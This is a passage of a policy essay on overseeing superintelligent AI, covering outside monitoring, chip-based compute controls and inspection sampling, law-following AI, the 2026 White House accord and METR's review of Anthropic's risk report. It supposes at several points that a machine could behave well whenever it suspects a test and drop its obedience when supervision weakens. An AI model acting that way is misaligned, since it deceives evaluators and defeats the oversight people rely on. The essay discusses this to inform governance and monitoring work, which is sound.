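The repeat measurements worked because a second team could measure the same chimney. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring a machine's goals. To monitor a superintelligence, outsiders would need access to its inner workings, time to study them and probably their own AI systems, which should come from a different developer. Even then, the machine could behave well whenever it suspected a test. Outside monitors would probably be more reliable at checking physical facts, such as how much electricity a data centre uses, than at judging what a machine intends.

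### Control of computing

Computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing power is unusually suitable for regulation because governments can detect, measure and withhold it, and because very few companies can make the best chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check how a data centre's chips had been used. Each chip would occasionally save a piece of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training to see whether the developer's records were true. If 1% of a data centre's chips had been used to break the rules, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, however large the centre was.

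A sample can't include chips that nobody has registered. Cottier and Bye could get only a rough figure from satellite pictures even for one of China's largest data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. A cluster that small could fit in an ordinary room, so inspectors would have to find it through sales records, informants and customs checks.

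The rules would also have to get stricter over time. Epoch AI estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability halved about every eight months. At that rate, work that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 1,600 in four years. Controls on chips could therefore delay a dangerous system and limit how many copies run, but they would become less effective unless governments also slowed research. They would not work on independent machines with their own chip factories.

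### Machines bound to obey the law

Designers could also build legal duties into the machines. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for AI agents that refuse actions that would be illegal if a person took them. A loyal machine without this limit would carry out criminal orders that many human employees would refuse. The limit would therefore protect people from a machine's owner as well as from the machine.

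Under their proposal, an AI would have legal duties without the rights of a legal person, which would be a more modest change than giving AIs the property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein want. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to Spanish law, which recognises some entities without legal personality. For instance, an estate can owe tax before its heirs have accepted it.

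Hernandez Delgado finds the legal part easier than the technical part, and doubts that developers can make a machine's obedience to law last. A machine might follow the law during testing, then stop when supervision weakens. The same danger applies to any goal that developers try to give a machine, so law-following AI doesn't avoid the alignment problem. But it might make the problem smaller, because laws are public, courts have already interpreted many of them, and people with different values can agree that officials should obey them.

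Even a perfectly law-abiding superintelligence could do great harm where the law has gaps. Large companies have legally avoided billions in tax by moving profits between countries, and a machine could find such gaps faster than legislatures could close them. In a multipolar world the machines would also obey different laws, some of which might allow them to harm people in other countries. And whoever controlled the legislature would control the machines, so designing them to obey the law would protect people only as long as they could vote out the lawmakers.

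### Rules and reviews in late 2026

None of these institutions existed for superintelligence by December 2026. The main American arrangement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

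On December 3 the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and that control standards and board reviews are due in January. The accord is still nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). A company that missed a deadline would face bad publicity and perhaps the government's displeasure. The companies will also choose their own auditors, a practice that worked badly in Gujarat.

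The government has another, more secretive process, a voluntary framework that federal agencies use to review the most advanced systems. In a coalition letter on September 9, the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. If the rules are secret, the public can't tell whether the government is enforcing them, though some secrecy is reasonable because a published test is easier to cheat on. The government also needs enough staff to understand what it reviews, and the think tank IFP recommends giving the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year.

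In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry shaping regulation to suit itself, for example by keeping out new competitors.

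Whether the charge is fair depends on the details of the law. If every developer had to spend $50 million on compliance, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, but one with $100 million would spend half. A rule that applied only to the few most capable models would mostly restrict Anthropic and its largest rivals. The waiting period would hurt the leader more than the companies behind it, because they could use the time to catch up. The charge would be stronger if the companies could also choose the evaluators or write the tests.

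Some of the pressure for rules came from AI companies' own employees. In July more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, which would be useful even to governments that hadn't decided whether to do so. The signatories also have leverage because companies still need many of them to build AI, as kings needed officers, but that leverage may not last.

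METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report gives some idea of how well outsiders can check a company's claims today. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

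METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these examples led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders with private access can therefore find weaknesses that the public can't see. But METR's agreement rested mostly on the limits of current models, which a superintelligence wouldn't have.
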